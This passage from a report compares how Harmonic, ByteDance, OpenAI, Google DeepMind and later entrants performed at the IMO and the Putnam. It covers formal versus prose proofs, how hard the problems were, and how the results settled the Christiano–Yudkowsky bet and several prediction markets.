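None of the four companies published enough for readers to compare how much time and computation their proofs took. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* shows that a company can easily publish more. It lists the time and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the system processed for each proof, such as 110 minutes and 7 million tokens for the first problem, and marks the four proofs that AxiomProver finished after the contest. In the discussion of Harmonic's proofs, David Michael Roberts argued for this kind of disclosure on commercial grounds, because customers who pay by usage need to know whether a success took one attempt or a hundred.

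### Human markers or Lean

Harmonic's main argument against prose proofs is that checking a complicated one can be almost as hard for a person as writing it. The coordinator's account of marking supports this. A clean proof that follows the expected route is quick to mark, but coordinators have to work out whether a messy or unusual one is valid and how many marks to deduct for any gap. AI proofs can be both messy and unusual. Epoch AI found OpenAI's writing oddly clipped, and noted that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models used paragraphs of algebra for a step in Problem 1 that Chen's solution covers in a sentence. A few experts can check five such proofs but not thousands, and research mathematics may have no marking scheme and few people able to judge the proofs.

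Riehl accepts this argument, and calls formal proofs "uniquely trustworthy", but still thinks the comparison with students is unfair because people had to adapt the questions for the formal systems, which then needed days to answer them. Defenders of the prose results can add that a Lean prover can submit thousands of wrong attempts to Lean and publish only the one that passes. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models could submit only one solution per problem and had no program to check it. Epoch AI sees their five complete proofs as a real advance in reliability that could matter in fields outside mathematics where experts recognise good work but software can't check it.

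The Lean files are better evidence than any mark that a machine produced correct proofs, apart from the exceptions above. For performance in an exam, Google DeepMind's certified score is the strongest evidence of the four, and Harmonic's "gold-medal-equivalent" is the weakest, because nobody outside the company knows the conditions. Myers calls the medal cutoffs "rather arbitrary in scientific terms" and would rather drop the medals and test all systems on the same Lean statements. Myers also wants companies that tackle unsolved problems to report their failures as well as their successes.

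### How hard the five problems were

Epoch AI doubts that any of the 2025 results revealed much about new AI capabilities. It relies on Chen's difficulty ratings, which run in steps of 5 and reflect how hard a problem is for strong students.

| Problem | Rating | Epoch AI's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Easy after a single insight |
| 2 | 20 | A grind |
| 3 | 25 | Surprisingly straightforward |
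| 4 | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | 15 | Straightforward |
| 6 | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction |

An IMO paper usually has two hard problems. The 2025 paper had only one, rated 50 for difficulty, and the next hardest was rated 25. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad. Solving every problem up to 25 and failing the one at 50 therefore doesn't show whether a system is better than its predecessors.

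Tests of public models support the same conclusion. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro four times on each problem, and Epoch AI says the model solved Problem 3 in its best run. This conflicts with Riehl's statement that no public model produced a completely correct solution in the same tests. But Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports gold-level results from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 when the models checked and revised their own proofs. GPT-5 came out after the contest, but the other two came out before it, which suggests that public models already had much of the ability.

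This leaves reliability as the main achievement for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI is more critical of Harmonic, which can't claim to have solved a new IMO problem harder than the hardest one AlphaProof solved. The same applies to ByteDance.

This argument is weaker for the formal systems than for the prose ones. *Seed-Prover* warns that the ratings may not reflect how hard a problem is for a language model to prove in Lean. Problem 1 supports this, since it has the lowest rating but took Seed Prover the longest. It is also a combinatorics problem, and AlphaProof solved neither of the 2024 combinatorics problems. Proving it in Lean was probably a bigger advance than its rating of 5 suggests.

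### The 2026 results

The Chinese social media company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO with its model dots-note-3.0, Richard Chen reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students matched them, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

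RedNote says its score is the first perfect one for a language model under the IMO's official marking. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote says the rules forbade human intervention and that the organisers marked the solutions. These conditions address most of the complaints about marking in 2025, although the details come from the company. Neither Chen nor InternetUA mentions an entry from Harmonic or ByteDance.

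InternetUA also reports an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math. Das reported 42 points for all four, but the article doesn't identify who marked the solutions. This may matter less for Axiom, because if its system wrote the six solutions in Lean, as it did at the Putnam, anyone with the files and a trustworthy Lean translation of the problems can check them.

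## Which bets and forecasts the results could settle

People had been betting on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO for years before 2025. The best-known bet was between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2008 IMO, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky won because of the natural-language results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If only Harmonic and ByteDance had reported results, Christiano would probably have won.

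### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky were debating the future of AI in November 2021 and looked for a near-term prediction on which they disagreed. They chose whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano gave this a probability of under 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it over 16%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility rather than money, and Christiano measured it in bits. If we take Christiano's forecast of an AI winning gold as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, a gold would earn Yudkowsky `log2(16/8) = 1` bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn `log2(92/84)`, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so onlookers could reasonably choose not to update much either way.

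He also wrote that a gold might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. A silver or bronze would not change his estimate, since he thought those much more likely. ByteDance's silver-medal score would therefore have had no effect on the bet even if it had met every other condition.

The conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for a contest between AI systems. Each system would receive the problems in Lean and return proofs that Lean could check within 10 minutes each. It would have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with unlimited computing power but no internet access and no partial credit. Its developers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the IMO. Yudkowsky called this last rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his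 forecast was about whether the technical capability existed.

### Christiano's conditions for 2025

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in detail how he would judge the result. He did so in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on a site where people bet with play money. The market would resolve YES if either he or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. His main conditions were:

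- The AI can write formal proofs in any system, or natural-language proofs in the style that contestants use. If it writes in natural language, it can generate many candidates but must choose one to submit.
- Only complete solutions earn points. A company can mark its own natural-language proofs if its conclusions look defensible.
- People can translate the problems, but the translation must not give a human contestant any meaningful help. If a problem asks for an answer, the AI has to find it.
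- The AI has 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
- The company must have chosen its software, parameters and computers before the contest, and must not adjust the system after seeing the problems.

Some traders had wanted to count a new model's score on the 2024 problems. According to Manifold, Christiano replied that he would judge only the 2025 IMO. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by the end of 2025", which could allow attempts on the 2025 problems after the contest. Christiano thought this was a different forecast and would have given it a probability of about 10%, but he said it wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on that basis.

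The time limit needed extra rules because companies often report a time for each problem rather than for the whole day. Christiano would assume that the system divided its time equally between the problems it had not yet solved. If a system solved Problem 4 almost instantly, it would have 4.5 hours left for Problems 5 and 6, or 2.25 hours each. A two-hour solution to Problem 5 would then count, but a three-hour solution would not.

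If a company didn't disclose how long its system ran, Christiano would ask. If the company didn't answer, he would assume that a system designed to benefit from a very large computing budget had taken too long. He doubted most of his finer points would matter, but thought this one might.

### Applying the conditions

| Result | Points without partial credit | Within 4.5 hours a day | Adjusted after seeing the problems | Meets the conditions |
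|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed Prover by the deadline | 28 | No | No sign of it | No |
| Seed Prover with its later proof of Problem 1 | 35 | No | No sign of it | No |
| Aristotle | 35 | Not disclosed | Retrained during the run | Probably not |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | No sign of it | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 35 | Yes | No sign of it | Yes |

Without its partial credit for Problem 1, Seed Prover's certified score falls to 28, short of 35. The time limit also rules out its three-day proofs of Problems 3 and 4, which leaves at most 14 points, below the bronze cutoff. Its later proof of Problem 1 took even longer, so the time limit rules that out too.

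Even the faster Seed Prover 1.5 would have scored only 14 points under a 4.5-hour limit, because it took longer than that on each of Problems 1, 3 and 4.

Aristotle is a closer case. It has the five complete proofs it needs, and they don't need a score from IMO markers because the conditions allow formal proofs in any system, including the geometry proof for Problem 2. Harmonic's translation of the problems is probably acceptable too. Joseph Myers says in Myers and Buzzard that the groups working on formal proofs didn't know a Lean version was available, so Harmonic can hardly be faulted for writing its own. A separate model found the answers, which seems to satisfy the condition as long as Harmonic's whole system counts as the AI.

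The main problem is Aristotle's running time. Its parallel searches and repeated attempts benefit from a lot of computing time. Unless Harmonic disclosed a time within the limit, Christiano would have rejected the result by default.

The retraining is harder to judge. It changed Aristotle's parameters during the run, which breaks a literal reading of the rule that someone must have chosen them before the contest. But the rule seems intended to stop companies from trying a different system after seeing one fail. Christiano allowed a system to choose between approaches by "any automated rule", and retraining by a fixed procedure is arguably similar. Students also learn from failed attempts during an exam. It would matter whether Harmonic set the procedure in advance or its staff decided what to retrain after seeing which problems remained unsolved.

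The two natural-language results meet the conditions fairly easily. OpenAI did its own marking, but Christiano had said he would accept this. His standard requires trusting the companies about time and preparation. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, was stricter and declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methodology had not been disclosed in advance.

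After OpenAI's announcement, the Manifold market rose to 93%. According to a later comment on Paul Christiano's post, the market resolved YES, "with Paul confirming".

### The hardest problem

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the same four IMOs. He defined the hardest problem in advance as Problem 6, unless Problem 6 was geometry, or Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. In either case, Problem 3 would count instead. In 2025 Problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and none of the four companies solved it.

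The forecast also covered 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3, which was the hardest under the forecast's definition. Problem 3 was combinatorics, while Problem 6, as a trader on Manifold pointed out, was a functional equation, which makes it algebra. AlphaProof also ran far over the time limit. The event Christiano thought unlikely therefore didn't happen in either year.

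*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says the outcome of the bet was "not super clear cut" for this reason. But Christiano had made two separate forecasts. He clearly did worse than Yudkowsky on the one they both made, and Yudkowsky never gave a number for the other, which was about the hardest problem. The failure to solve that problem is only weak evidence for Christiano's 4%, since someone who had said 40% would not have been very surprised either.

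The 2025 results do support the reasoning behind Christiano's forecasts. In the comments on the 2022 post, he explained that he was more confident about the hardest problems than about gold, because an AI might win gold in a year when the other problems happened to suit machines. A former IMO silver medallist thought Christiano still underestimated this possibility. He gave the example of the 2015 contest, where a specialised system might have scored 35 on the five easiest problems while being far from able to solve the combinatorics in Problem 6. In 2025, AI systems did score 35 in this way, although the ones that met the time limit were not specialised.

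Christiano was less accurate about how an AI would win gold. He wrote on Manifold that he had mainly worried about a more traditional theorem prover winning in a year when the gold cutoff was 28 or lower. Seed Prover's 28 points would have won gold in such a year if nobody had enforced the time limit. Instead, two language models writing ordinary prose reached the highest cutoff in 20 years. He had said that a gold without the hardest problem would move his views on AI in the same direction as a full success, but by less.

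### What other forecasters expected

Christiano's 8% was not unusual. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts about AI and other global risks from 169 people between June and October 2022, including domain experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the domain experts gave the gold-level performance of July 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

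On Christiano's measure, the experts scored about 1.9 bits more than the superforecasters. This is only one question, but both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The superforecasters' lower probabilities on AI don't seem to reflect poor forecasting in general, since the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

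*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a series of median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Most of the change came before any AI had reached a silver-medal score.

### Markets with stricter rules

Several markets had similar questions but very different rules. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* was close to Christiano's version. It allowed formal proofs, imposed the students' time limit, and required a report by 20 August 2025. One trader noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another suggested that the real-money markets were probably about open-source AI.

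The betting site Polymarket ran a question on whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of 2025. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a page that tracks the market's trades, the question could resolve YES only if an AI won the Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, as confirmed by the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize respectively. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* similarly relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize.

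Neither source was likely to declare a winner. In the Lean community discussions by Myers and Buzzard, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described the Grand Challenge in November 2024 as "basically an inactive idea from many years ago". He said that its former leader, Daniel Selsam, lost interest after becoming convinced that informal proofs were the way forward. The 2025 results suggest that Selsam was at least partly right. When they came out, Eric Wieser, another participant in the discussions, didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the challenge's presumed conditions, especially the one about open source.

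The AIMO Prize offers $5 million to the first AI model that reaches gold-medal standard in a competition the prize has approved. The winner also has to follow a protocol for sharing its work publicly. A private model can't win by doing well on the IMO problems, even if IMO coordinators mark its proofs.

Traders evidently understood this. About $1 million was traded on the Polymarket question, and in the last recorded trades, a share that would pay $1 if the answer was NO cost 99.9 cents. Someone who saw only the title and the price might have concluded that AI was far from winning gold. The same problem affects Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, which uses the same two sources. Its prices implied only a 15 to 22% chance of YES in August 2026, after RedNote and Huawei had announced perfect scores in July. Only about $10,000 has been traded in that market, so the exact price means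 little.

Other markets required public access rather than open source. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was about whether members of the public could have produced gold-medal solutions with an existing model. Its creator resolved it NO on 29 July because none of the public models MathArena tested had come close to gold. A trader objected that Huang and Yang had just reported success with such models. The creator replied that Huang and Yang had given the model hints, and that anyone who already knows the solutions can nudge a model towards them. But the creator promised to refund YES bettors twice their lost winnings if the same models and prompts also produced gold or near-gold results on the 2026 problems.

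This is a reasonable test of whether the prompts contained hidden help. But the market closed only days after the contest, so outsiders had little time to try the models properly. A similar Manifold market, *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026*, had a deadline at the end of the year and a limit of 9 hours for all six problems. It stood at 91% in December, after a result from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The market's creator expected to count the result unless DeepSeek had trained on questions modelled on the 2025 problems.

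The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also remained open after the July announcements. In autumn 2025, its forecasters estimated that this would happen on 15 August 2026.

### If only the formal results had existed

| Question | Main conditions | Outcome in 2025 | With only the formal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: gold at any IMO by the end of 2025 | 4.5 hours a day; Christiano or Yudkowsky decides | YES | Probably NO |
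| Manifold: gold at the 2025 IMO | 4.5 hours a day; no internet | YES on its rules | Probably NO |
| Manifold: AI accessible before the 2025 IMO | Public access; creator decides | NO | NO |
| Manifold: publicly available language model | Public access; 9 hours in total; problems in natural language | 91% YES in December | NO |
| Polymarket's 2025 question | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize decides | NO share at 99.9 cents | NO |
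| Kalshi: gold before 2026 | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets decide | NO on its rules | NO |
| Metaculus: open-source gold | Open-source system | Still open in autumn | Still open |
| Private $500 bet with Michael Vassar | Gold-equivalent score on the latest IMO; Mowshowitz decides disputes | YES on its terms | Possibly YES |

The bet with Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's research institute, is the only one that the formal results might have settled on their own. Its terms were similar to the Metaculus question's but didn't require the AI to be open source. The main test was a score equivalent to gold on the most recent IMO, so Aristotle's five proofs might have been enough. Vassar could still have objected that a score is equivalent only if achieved in the time students have, and Mowshowitz would have had to decide.

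Harmonic could have changed the answer for the first two Manifold markets by showing that Aristotle had finished each day's problems within 4.5 hours. The second market's rules would have helped Harmonic in one way, since they didn't explicitly require the AI to find the answers. But they did say that the problems could not be in the training set, and Aristotle trained on its own attempts at the problems. The market's creator would have had to decide whether learning during the test broke a rule meant to stop models from seeing the problems beforehand.
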